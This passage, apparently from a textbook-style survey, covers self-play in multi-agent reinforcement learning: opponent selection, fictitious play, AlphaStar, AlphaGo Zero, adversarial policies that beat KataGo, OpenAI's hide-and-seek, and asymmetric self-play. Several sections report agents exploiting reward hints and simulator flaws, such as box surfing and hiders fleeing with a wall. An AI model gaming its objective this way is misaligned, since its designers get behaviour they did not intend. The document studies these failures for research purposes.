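The dense reward also included terms specific to each contest. Wrestlers lost reward for being far from the center of the ring, and kickers lost reward when they were far from the ball or the ball was far from the goal. A blocker earned more when its opponent was farther from the finish, which hinted that it should block but not how. Bansal and colleagues adapted most of these terms from earlier work on walking and did not tune their weights.

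They found the hints crucial for learning, but also that the hints had to end. Agents that received the dense reward throughout training lost clearly to agents whose hints had faded. Among the agents with permanent hints, the wrestlers merely stood up and moved toward the center, the goalkeeper stayed on its feet without defending, and the kicker carried the ball toward the goal. These agents were maximizing the hints, as in the corridor with a bonus for each step forward.

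Competition supplied the opponent's tactics, but the researchers also had to adjust the difficulty of Kick and Defend by hand. If the ball always started in the same place, the kicker learned to shoot only from there. If the starting positions varied widely from the beginning, it never learned to kick. So they started with little variation and increased it during training. They added the goalkeeper's two bonuses because these made its defending look more realistic.

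Some of what the agents learned was useful without an opponent. Bansal and colleagues placed a humanoid wrestler alone in simulated gusts of wind and counted how many steps it stayed up, up to 500. In the weakest wind it averaged 372 steps, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained alone to walk. In the strongest wind, the wrestler averaged 123 steps and the walker 95. The walker had never practiced being pushed, though, and an agent trained alone against random pushes might have done as well as the wrestler, so the test doesn't show that learning the skill required competition.

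### Choosing the opponent

In Run to Goal, training failed when each agent played against the newest version of its opponent, which is usually the strongest. One ant became better early on, and the other never recovered, probably because it had almost no wins to learn from. Training went much better when each agent faced randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. The weaker agent could then win some games, and the stronger one had to keep beating strategies it had met before.

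Bansal and colleagues tested how old the copies used as training opponents should be. They trained simulated sumo wrestlers in four ways and had them play one another. Some games ended in draws.

| Opponents during training | Humanoid: wins / losses | Ant: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version only | 25% / 53% | 34% / 41% |
| Newest fifth of all versions | 40% / 40% | 36% / 42% |
| Newest half | 63% / 17% | 36% / 41% |
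| All versions | 35% / 54% | 50% / 32% |

Training against only the newest version of the opponent produced the fewest wins for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best alternative differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so the other wrestler learns nothing from it. Adjusting the difficulty is therefore not fully automatic, because a designer has to decide which opponents the agent will meet.

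Older versions of one agent may still be too similar to each other. After very long training, agents adapted so closely to their particular opponent that they did poorly against agents from other runs. The researchers therefore trained three policies together, each playing against current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid from this group did significantly better than the best of three trained separately, but for ants, training the policies together made little difference.

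### Winning every time and getting nowhere

Old opponents also matter because an agent can keep beating its latest rival without getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always learns the best response to its newest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but version 4 is identical to version 1 and loses to version 2.

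Balduzzi and colleagues point out that simple self-play assumes this won't happen. It takes for granted that an agent that beats the latest version can also beat all the earlier ones. This is true if each agent has a single rating f and the result depends only on the difference:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

No such ratings exist for rock, paper and scissors, because paper would need a higher rating than rock, scissors a higher rating than paper, and rock a higher rating than scissors.

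One remedy is to train each new version against all the past ones equally, a method called fictitious play. The table shows each move's total score against all the versions so far, counting 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The next version plays the move with the highest total. If two moves share the highest total, it switches to the one that the last version did not play.

| Past versions playing rock, paper, scissors | Rock scores | Paper scores | Scissors scores | Next version plays |
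|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Paper |
| 1, 2, 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Scissors |
| 1, 2, 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Scissors |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Scissors |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | Rock |

The moves still rotate, but their shares even out. After 300 versions, 100 play rock, 101 play paper and 99 play scissors. If an agent picks one of these versions at random for each game, no opponent can gain more than 1/300 of a point per game on average. An opponent who faced only version 300 and knew its move could win every time. The improvement is in the mixture of versions, so researchers have to keep the old policies or train one network to play like the mixture.

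Each move's share approaches one third, and equal shares are the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fictitious play approaches an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, provided each new version is a best response. A neural network trained for a limited time on a complicated game may not learn a best response.

### Populations of opponents

Giving every old version equal weight can waste time on opponents that no longer pose a challenge. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) proposed a more general method, policy-space response oracles. The method keeps a collection of policies and estimates the average result of each pairing. It uses this table of results to calculate how often each policy should appear as an opponent, for example by finding the table's Nash equilibrium. It then trains a new policy against that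 mixture, adds it to the collection and repeats. Putting all the weight on the last policy gives the rock-paper-scissors cycle, and weighting all policies equally gives fictitious play.

The table takes more computation to fill as the collection grows. With 100 policies for each of two players, it has 10,000 entries, and each one requires playing games. The extra computation can be worthwhile in games with many cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues tested several versions of the method on Colonel Blotto, in which players divide limited resources among several contests, and on a related game. All of them did much better than ordinary self-play. A later variant, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), uses language models to generate the policies.

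DeepMind used a population on a much larger scale for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build armies and fight while seeing only part of the map, and strategies can beat one another in cycles. In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, described a league of twelve learning agents with different roles:

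- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, played against themselves and all past players, and most often against those that beat them.
- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

An exploiter's strategy was useful even if it beat only the main agent, because the main agent then had to learn to counter it. Training took 44 days and used 32 specialized chips for each agent, or about 17,000 chip-days across all agents. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players.

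In smaller experiments on one map, Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents. Plain self-play produced a strong agent, but it lost the ability to beat some of its earlier versions. Its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that also trained against older versions.

AlphaStar began learning StarCraft by imitating recorded human games, which alone put it above 84% of human players. During reinforcement learning, it lost reward when its choices moved too far from the imitation policy's, and part of the time it earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. In experiments on one map, an agent with all this help reached a rating of 1,540, while an agent without human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent.

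Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent skilled with ground units will do worse at first if it tries to use aircraft. Aircraft become useful only after a precise series of actions over thousands of steps, which random exploration is very unlikely to produce. Opponents of the right strength don't solve this problem if none of them has learned to use aircraft either.

### Go without human games

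DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, also relied on people. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained it to predict human moves in 30 million positions, then improved it by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions. After self-play, the policy won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people.

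Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random play and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it trained. One neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search used the network to explore continuations, and it usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. After the game, training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the actual winner, which made later searches stronger.

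Unlike the original AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero played only against its best version so far. A new version replaced that version if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it. The researchers saw none of the cycling or forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect.

They compared AlphaGo Zero with three programs that had learned from people:

| Opponent | Use of human games | Result |
|---|---|---|
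| A network of the same design | Imitated human moves, with no self-play | AlphaGo Zero was stronger within 24 hours of training |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | Started from human games, then used self-play | AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 after three days of training |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Started from human games, then used almost the same training method as AlphaGo Zero | A larger AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 after 40 days |

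The network that imitated people was better at predicting professional moves but worse at winning. It wasn't trained through self-play, so the comparison only shows that self-play beat imitation alone. The match against AlphaGo Master is a closer test of whether starting from human games helps. Master also used handcrafted information about the board, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. Even so, a program trained without demonstrations beat the best one that had used them, which was the strongest early evidence that a system could reach superhuman skill without them.

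Go has advantages that many tasks lack. AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules, so it could simulate the result of any move and score a finished game without error. Nobody could give a robot such an exact simulator of a kitchen. AlphaGo Zero's designers also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, and they matched the network's structure to the board's grid.

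AlphaGo Zero also needed a great deal of computation to replace the human games. In its first three days it played 4.9 million games, at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game averaged 200 moves, playing that many games one after another would take more than 12 years. StarCraft games are much longer and have far more possible actions. AlphaStar's results suggest that more self-play alone would have been a poor substitute for human games in StarCraft.

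### An amateur strategy that beats the champion

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether self-play had left obvious weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which had learned mainly by self-play. Self-play should have removed such weaknesses, since agents learn to exploit their own errors, and AlphaGo Zero's smooth progress had suggested that Go has few cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors.

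"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an attacker trained against fixed copies of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program, so it first played early versions of KataGo and then later ones that searched more positions before each move.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing in such positions, and trained a new attacker against the repaired program.

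The new attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against a version of KataGo that lacked the added rule and was already much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched about 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour even on a powerful home computer.

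This attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, yet amateurs can easily beat the attacker. This is the same kind of cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, which many researchers had expected to disappear at this level of play. One of the researchers behind the attack, a strong Go player, learned the attacker's strategy from game records and used it without computer assistance to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

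KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from handwritten positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo with a slightly different version of the trick. Online players found more variations, and the developer added those positions too, so people were supplying examples that self-play had failed to generate.

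In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others. One automated the contest between attack and defense. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and trained it entirely by self-play. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker won when the defender searched about 65,000 positions per move.

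| Defense | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from handwritten positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

After the nine rounds, KataGo reliably beat all the attackers it had already faced, but not the final one, which had trained with about a quarter as much computation as the defender. All the attackers captured a ring of stones, but they differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find each variation about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo apparently had to learn them separately.

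Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. If neither copy understands how to capture a ring, neither will try to, and self-play will contain few games in which the mistake leads to a loss. The experiments don't prove this explanation, because all the programs the researchers attacked had learned by self-play. A comparison with a strong program trained in another way would be a better test.

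Methods with more varied opponents might find such weaknesses earlier, and Tseng and colleagues suggest policy-space response oracles as one candidate. AlphaStar's exploiters had a similar purpose, but AlphaStar played its online games anonymously, so those games didn't test whether an opponent could find a weakness by studying it. Searching for weaknesses also takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

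## The hide-and-seek experiment

The wrestlers that Bansal and colleagues trained could use little except their own bodies. In the hide-and-seek experiment, Baker and colleagues gave agents boxes and ramps they could move, but no reward for touching them. Some agents still learned to build shelters, and others learned to break into them. These results are the main evidence for the claim that competing agents can supply each other with new tasks.

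### The rules

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a physics simulator. Any agent can move the boxes and ramps, but not the walls. A program generates a new layout for each episode, varying the rooms, the number and sizes of the boxes, and the starting positions.

An agent can move, turn, grab and drag the nearest object, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so seekers can't pull apart a shelter made of boxes the hiders have locked. An agent sees objects and other agents only when they are in front of it and nothing is in the way. It also has sensors that measure the distance to its surroundings in every direction.

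An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 40%, or 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward. On each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. Over an episode, these rewards add up to between −144 and 144. Because every hider loses a point when any one of them is visible, hiders have a reason to protect each other. An agent that strays too far outside the play area receives −10.

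### Training with a critic that sees everything

All the agents used the same policy network, but each one acted on its own observations and memory. When the researchers gave each agent a separate network, the agents went through the same stages but needed more experience.

As with the stacking arm, a critic estimated future rewards during training. An action became more likely if it led to more reward than the critic had estimated. The hide-and-seek critic received the complete state of the world, including objects and opponents that the agent couldn't see.

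Suppose a hider is inside a shelter while a seeker drags a ramp toward the wall outside. A critic with only the hider's view would predict that the hider will stay safe, so the seeker's arrival would seem random. A critic that receives the ramp's position can predict the loss before it happens. This makes its estimates less noisy, so it is easier to determine during training which actions helped. The critic isn't needed after training, so the trained agents play without any hidden information.

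When the researchers limited the critic to what the agent could see, the agents never got past the third of the six stages.

### Six stages

The times in the table are approximate and count from the start of training.

| Stage | New strategy | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers follow them | From early in training |
| Shelters | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and stay inside | 25 million |
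| Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and climb over the wall | 100 million |
| Ramp defense | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| Surf defense | Hiders lock all the boxes before building their shelter | After box surfing |

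At first, seekers can get more reward by chasing better. Once the hiders have a closed shelter, even a perfect chaser receives −1 on every step, and the seekers can improve only by getting inside.

Seekers can use ramps to get over the wall, but a seeker that pushes a ramp halfway there scores no better than one that wanders around. It can learn only from the few episodes in which it happens to get over. The stacking arm had the same difficulty with its sparse reward. This difficulty may be why seekers took another 75 million episodes to start using ramps. The hiders needed only about 10 million to respond, perhaps because they already knew how to drag and lock things.

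The researchers expected no new strategies after ramp defense, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But agents could still climb a locked ramp, and about 270 million episodes later, seekers learned to bring a box to the ramp, climb onto the box and ride it across the play area. This works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it is holding underneath it moves too. The hiders then learned to lock every box so that the seekers couldn't ride them.

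The hiders kept their earlier skills and added to them, instead of cycling through the same strategies as players can in rock-paper-scissors. At the last stage they still built shelters, but first they had to secure the boxes they weren't using. They had only 96 steps to do all this, so teammates had to share the work.

### The cost of a run

In a measured run with the standard settings, the agents took 34 hours to reach ramp defense. They played 132.3 million episodes, or about 31.7 billion steps, which is somewhat more than the rounded times in the table suggest.

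The system therefore simulated about 260,000 steps per second. OpenAI did not disclose how many computers it used. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) later ran OpenAI's published simulator on a fast desktop processor and got 6,900 steps per second (*An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*). At that speed, matching OpenAI's rate would take roughly 38 such processors, not counting the computation needed to train the networks.

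Agents also needed a lot of experience for each policy update. The standard batch contained 64,000 stretches of play, each ten steps long. With 32,000, agents reached ramp defense in a similar number of episodes but took more time. With 8,000 or 16,000, they did not reach it within the number of episodes the researchers allowed. A small batch may contain too few rare successes, such as a climb over a wall, for them to stand out from the randomness of the other games. Longer training might have worked, but a laboratory that could afford only small batches would probably have concluded that the agents couldn't learn to use ramps.

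The researchers also had to work out what the agents had learned, since the rewards don't show this clearly. They tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how often agents locked them. OpenAI warns that such measures can be ambiguous, and that designing enough of them will become difficult and labor-intensive as environments grow.

### Rewarding novelty instead

Baker and colleagues also tested intrinsic motivation in the same kind of world, mainly by counting visits to each state. In a common version of this method, the reward for visiting a state for the Nth time is

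1 / √N

The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1, so an agent has to keep finding new states.

The results depended on what the researchers counted as a state. When they counted only the positions of the boxes on the floor, agents could find new states only by moving boxes, and they moved the boxes a lot. When the count also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agents moved around less and moved the boxes much less.

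A simple calculation suggests why. If the floor is divided into a 10-by-10 grid, one box has 100 possible positions. Including its rotation and its speed in two directions, with ten possible values for each, gives 100,000 combinations. Two boxes have 10 billion. If the agents' positions and movements also count, nearly every state is new, so an agent rewarded for reaching new states can get almost as much reward by turning around on the spot as by pushing a box.

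The researchers also tried random network distillation, which was designed for complicated observations. It trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network, and rewards the agent when the prediction is wrong, which happens more often in unfamiliar situations. With the full observations, it did slightly better than counting states.

The comparison supports the claim that novelty alone is a poor guide in a complicated world, at least for these two methods. It doesn't show that hide-and-seek works without human guidance, because the researchers steered both groups of agents. They steered one toward the boxes by counting box positions, and the other less directly, by choosing a game about staying out of sight and supplying boxes that block the view. OpenAI also judged the hide-and-seek agents' behavior "far more human interpretable" by watching them, and people easily see the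 purpose of a shelter.

### Five tests of transfer

If competition is to replace the work of specifying tasks, the skills it produces should be useful outside the game. Baker and colleagues tested this by taking agents that had learned hide-and-seek and training them further on five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents first trained on the novelty reward.

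| Test | What the agent has to do | Agents trained on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch objects move out of view and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than one of the other groups |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Better than both |
| Sequential lock | Find out the order in which four boxes have to be locked, and lock them | Better than both |
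| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked places | Better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Slightly worse than one of the other groups |

Hide-and-seek helped modestly on three tests. It gave no advantage in shelter construction, which is particularly disappointing because building shelters was the main thing the hiders had learned to do.

The researchers think the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game. A hider might be able to enclose itself before the seekers start moving, but not be able to apply the same movements to a cylinder. They suggest that the agents did better on three of the tests because they could reuse what they had learned about representing objects and positions, while the other two required them to reuse whole skills, which is harder. OpenAI expects skills to transfer better if agents have to use them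 in more varied environments. That is plausible, since XLand's agents improved at games they had never practiced, but the hide-and-seek experiment did not test it.

The researchers also had to write reward functions by hand for the five tests, and these included hints. An agent that had taught itself to build shelters in hide-and-seek still needed a person to specify the shelter in the test, and it learned the task no faster than an agent without that experience. Judging by these tests, self-play removed the work of specifying skills inside the game but saved little of that work outside it.

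### How much the designers contributed

Agents learned to build, climb and sabotage from a single rule about visibility that didn't mention tools. OpenAI says it didn't know the environment supported some of the agents' strategies.

However, the researchers had made every object that the agents used and given the hiders a head start, without which they would have had little time to build. The researchers also wrote the program that varied the layouts. When they varied the layouts less, the agents went through fewer stages.

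Changing the objective also changed the agents' behavior. In some versions of the game, the researchers added food for the agents to collect, and in one of these the hiders learned to trap the seekers instead of shutting themselves in. The researchers could influence what the agents learned, but they had to run the training to see what effect a change would have.

The researchers also had to repair the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early version in which the play area had no boundary. The hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run away forever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers. This kept them hidden but made the rest of the world irrelevant. The researchers put a stop to it, and the penalty of −10 now discourages agents from leaving the area. The work of designing the reward function includes the training and observation it took to discover that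 this penalty was needed.

Baker and colleagues also count box surfing among the agents' exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment. A robot could not travel by pulling on the crate under its own feet, so the last two of the six stages depend on a flaw in the simulation. Without the flaw, training might well have ended at ramp defense, as the researchers had expected. Surfing is still good evidence that competition can uncover strategies nobody thought of, but it is weaker evidence that those strategies will be useful outside the simulator. Someone who wanted useful strategies would have to find and fix each flaw, much like the builders of tasks for language models.

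Baker and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the game allows only a limited range of strategies and that agents will probably not go beyond the six stages unless someone changes the environment. Hide-and-seek therefore also limits what agents can learn, although they had to overcome several of their opponents' strategies before reaching that limit.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the progress required opponents that kept learning. The researchers could have tested this by freezing the seekers at the ramp-use stage and training new hiders against them. If the new hiders had still learned to build shelters and lock the ramps, the sequence of opponents would matter less than the argument implies. If they had lost every game and learned nothing, that would be strong evidence that gradually improving opponents help. The contests of Bansal and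 colleagues suggest that the second result is quite possible, since the weaker of two ants stopped learning once its opponent was too far ahead.

### Repeating the experiment

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) report the closest replication in *SRL*, which describes their system for running reinforcement learning on many computers at once. They used the same environment settings, network and learning algorithm as the original, and their agents went through the first four stages. Their system reached ramp defense up to three times as fast as OpenAI had reported, or five times as fast when graphics processors also ran the policies during play. The other open-source systems they tried could not handle training at this scale.

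Mei and colleagues then doubled the size of the map without giving the hiders more time to prepare. With the same computing resources, the agents took almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps. The largest of these runs used more than 15,000 processor cores and 32 graphics processors. The comparison with the original covers behaviors only up to ramp defense, so it does not test whether box surfing appears reliably. The replication is not fully independent, because Yi Wu worked on both papers.

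Wu was also part of a team that reduced the amount of experience needed by starting many practice games in the middle instead of at the beginning (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*). The team explains the advantage with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player has to win n rounds in a row to earn any reward. With random play and n = 10, this happens once in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, games. If practice starts at the last round, the player wins one game in three. Once it has learned the value of reaching that round, it can practice the one before, and so on. The experience needed then grows in proportion to n instead of 3ⁿ.

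In hide-and-seek, nobody knows in advance which moments are worth practicing. The method stores situations from earlier games and gives each one a weight:

weight = α × (recent change in its estimated value)² + disagreement between the two sides' estimates

The number α sets the balance between the two terms. If the estimates for a situation are still changing, the agents are probably still learning how to play it. In a zero-sum game, one side's expected gain should equal the other's expected loss, so a mismatch between the two sides' estimates is another sign that the agents have more to learn. The system starts 70% of games from stored situations, favoring those with high weights, and the rest from the normal starting positions.

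While agents were learning to build shelters, many of the practice games began with the hiders already inside a room. Later, many began with the seeker close to a wall, where it was more likely to discover how to use a ramp. The agents went through four stages with half the experience that ordinary self-play required. The game was much simpler, with two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and a single room, and every agent could see everything. The last stage was ramp defense, because a seeker who can't move the ramp can't get into the room. The method also requires returning to any earlier moment in a game, which is easy in a simulator but not with a real robot.

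Shacklett and colleagues made the simulation much faster by rewriting the game so that thousands of copies run together on one graphics processor. Their version runs 1.9 million steps per second, about 270 times as many as OpenAI's simulator on the desktop processor. They estimate that a single consumer graphics card could complete the 115 billion steps needed for the whole sequence of strategies in about a day and a half, including training. With the older simulator on one desktop computer, it would take 40 days just to see the first use of ramps. These are projections from the measured speed, not the results of a completed run. If they are right, computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to repeating the experiment, although someone had to rewrite the environment first.

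### Changing the agents

In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) let the agents fly. Flying agents have no use for ramps, so the researchers built rooms with doors and windows that the hiders could block. The agents learned to chase and to build shelters, but with considerably more help than in the original experiment. The hiders received a reward for each opening they closed, and they practiced on four levels of increasing difficulty designed by the researchers.

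When Kamal and colleagues left out the levels, the hiders only learned to run away. That test lasted just 3.3 million steps, which is too short to show that hiders need such a curriculum. The original agents had played for about 6 billion steps (25 million episodes of 240 steps) before they built shelters. Kamal and colleagues say their hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps instead of 25 million, but the 25 million are episodes, and the two groups of agents had different rewards and worlds. The study is more useful as an example of how researchers with a small computing budget write hints and design easier levels, the kind of work that self-play was supposed to replace. The study's agents also found new flaws in the physics. Seekers passed through walls after hitting them at high speed, and hiders wedged themselves into corners to avoid the penalty for a collision.

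In the most recent version, *AgentGarten* (2026), one hider and one seeker play in a physics simulation. Both are based on pretrained AI models, so they start with a great deal of knowledge. They see the world through first-person images generated by a neural network, and they keep playbooks that they revise after reflecting on their games. The agents again built shelters, used ramps and developed defenses against these tactics.

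*AgentGarten* reports its results alongside the 25 million and 100 million episodes that the original agents needed for shelters and ramps, but warns against comparing their efficiency directly. The original agents began with random behavior and had to discover that a box can block a door. That idea probably appears many times in a pretrained model's training data, which may also include descriptions of the 2019 experiment. The model's quick progress is therefore weak evidence that competition creates new skills, but it suggests that agents can skip much of the early trial and error if they first learn from human-produced material.

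## One agent that sets goals for another

The skills agents learned in hide-and-seek were hard to use elsewhere, because the agents had learned them only as ways to hide or to find someone. Asymmetric self-play aims at more general skills. One agent produces a result, such as one block stacked on another, and a second agent must reproduce it. If the first agent keeps finding new results, the second should learn to produce many different ones. A person can then set a goal for the second agent without writing a reward function or recording a demonstration.

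### Alice acts, and Bob repeats or reverses it

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*. Two policies, named Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same body. Alice acts for a while and then chooses a "stop" action, which hands control to Bob. In the repeat version, the environment resets to its starting state, and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. In the reverse version, the environment does not reset, and Bob has to return it to its starting state. If Alice opened a door, Bob has to open it in the repeat version and close it in the reverse version.

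The rewards depend only on how long each agent takes:

R_B = −γt_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

t_A is the number of steps before Alice stops, and t_B is the number of steps Bob needs. γ scales the rewards and is unrelated to the discount factor. The two agents share a time limit, and if Bob fails, t_B is set to the number of steps that remained when Alice stopped. The table shows Alice's reward for γ = 0.1 and a limit of 30 steps.

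| Alice's steps | What Bob does | Bob's steps | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Succeeds as quickly as Alice | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Succeeds after a detour | 12 | 0.7 |
| 5 | Fails | 25 | 2.0 |
| 14 | Fails | 16 | 0.2 |
| 15 or more | Fails | 15 or fewer | 0 |

Alice gets the most reward by finding the shortest task that Bob can't do, which is probably only a little beyond Bob's current ability. Once Bob has learned it, Alice no longer gets a reward for it and has to find another, so nobody has to write a list of tasks or decide when to make them harder.

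### Why Bob should learn every route

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that under ideal conditions, Bob learns the shortest route from any state to any other. They assume a finite number of states, actions that always have the same result, and policies stored as tables with an entry for each combination of current state and goal. Episodes must be able to start in any state. The game must either reset or take place in a world where returning from a state is as quick as reaching it.

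Suppose that training has reached an equilibrium, so that neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The argument then has three steps:

1. Alice's reward must be zero. If it were positive, Bob would be taking longer than Alice on some task and could gain by switching to the shortest route.
2. Bob must take the shortest route on every task that Alice sets, or Bob could still improve.
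3. Bob must also know the shortest route on tasks that Alice never sets. If Bob were slow on one of them, Alice could set it, take the shortest route and earn a positive reward, so this wouldn't be an equilibrium.

The time limit weakens the conclusion. In the example, Alice earns nothing for a task of 15 steps or more even if Bob fails, so Alice has no incentive to set such tasks. Training also changes a policy in small steps, and Alice may never try the task on which Bob is slow. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and say they can guarantee nothing when neural networks replace the tables. When they trained a simulated worm to swim, Alice mostly went in one direction, so Bob mostly learned to swim that way. They suggest training several Alices that must behave differently from one another.

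### The first experiments

In most of the experiments, Bob alternated between self-play and a target task with its own reward. The researchers tested whether self-play reduced the number of attempts Bob needed at the target task.

In a maze with a light switch, a key switch and a locked door, Bob had to turn on the light, open the door and reach a flag. Bob learned the task much faster with self-play than without it. At first Alice touched none of the objects. Later Alice's tasks involved one object, and eventually two or three. When the researchers replaced Alice with a policy that acted at random, that policy never used more than one object, and Bob learned more slowly.

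Self-play also helped Bob learn to build soldiers in StarCraft, which requires mining minerals and then building a barracks. It worked better there than a reward for visiting rarely seen states. In a task where a car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley, self-play did about as well as two established methods that reward exploration. The worm began to earn reward earlier with self-play than with those methods but ended up at a similar level.

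In these comparisons, Sukhbaatar and colleagues count only attempts at the target task. They exclude self-play because it uses none of that task's rewards, but it still takes simulation time. Self-play made up 1% to 20% of training in most of the experiments, and three quarters of the steps in one version of the worm task.

The designer's choice of how self-play episodes began could also help or hurt Bob. In the maze's target task, the light was always off at the start. The repeat version worked well when the light also started off in half the self-play episodes. When it started off in only 30% of them, the repeat version did poorly and the reverse version did well, because Bob often had to turn the light back on after Alice had turned it off. A designer who knew nothing about the target task could not have known which version to choose.

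### Five goals on a table

In 2021, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI trained a robot arm entirely by asymmetric self-play and then tested it on tasks that people had designed separately. *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* describes the experiments, all done in simulation.

The arm has a gripper and works at a table with objects on it. A goal specifies a position and an orientation for each object. Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, 100 in the experiments with one or two blocks, and the final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Bob starts from the same initial arrangement as Alice, on a separate copy of the table. They repeat this for up to five goals in an episode. If Bob fails to reach one, the rest of Bob's turns in the episode also count as failures, while Alice continues to set goals.

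Bob's reward is sparse. Bob gets 1 point when an object comes within 4 cm and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its target, loses the point if the object moves away again, and gets 5 more when all the objects are in place. Bob gets nothing for reaching towards a block or grasping it, unlike the Lego-stacking arm, whose handwritten reward gave points for such steps.

| Alice's goal | Alice's reward if Bob succeeds | Alice's reward if Bob fails |
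|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 | 6 |
| Valid, but with an object outside the allowed area | −2 | 3 |
| Invalid, because nothing moved or an object fell off the table | 0, and the episode ends | 0, and the episode ends |

Alice earns 5 points when Bob fails, regardless of how long either of them took. The researchers also tried the earlier time-based reward, which worked about equally well. The other values in the table discourage Alice from setting unwanted goals but don't rule them out, since she still earns more for a goal outside the allowed area that Bob fails to reach than for a valid goal that he can reach.

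### Demonstrations without a demonstrator

Each goal Alice sets comes with a recording of one way to reach it. In addition to reinforcement learning, Plappert and colleagues used behavior cloning on these recordings, so Bob learned partly by imitating Alice.

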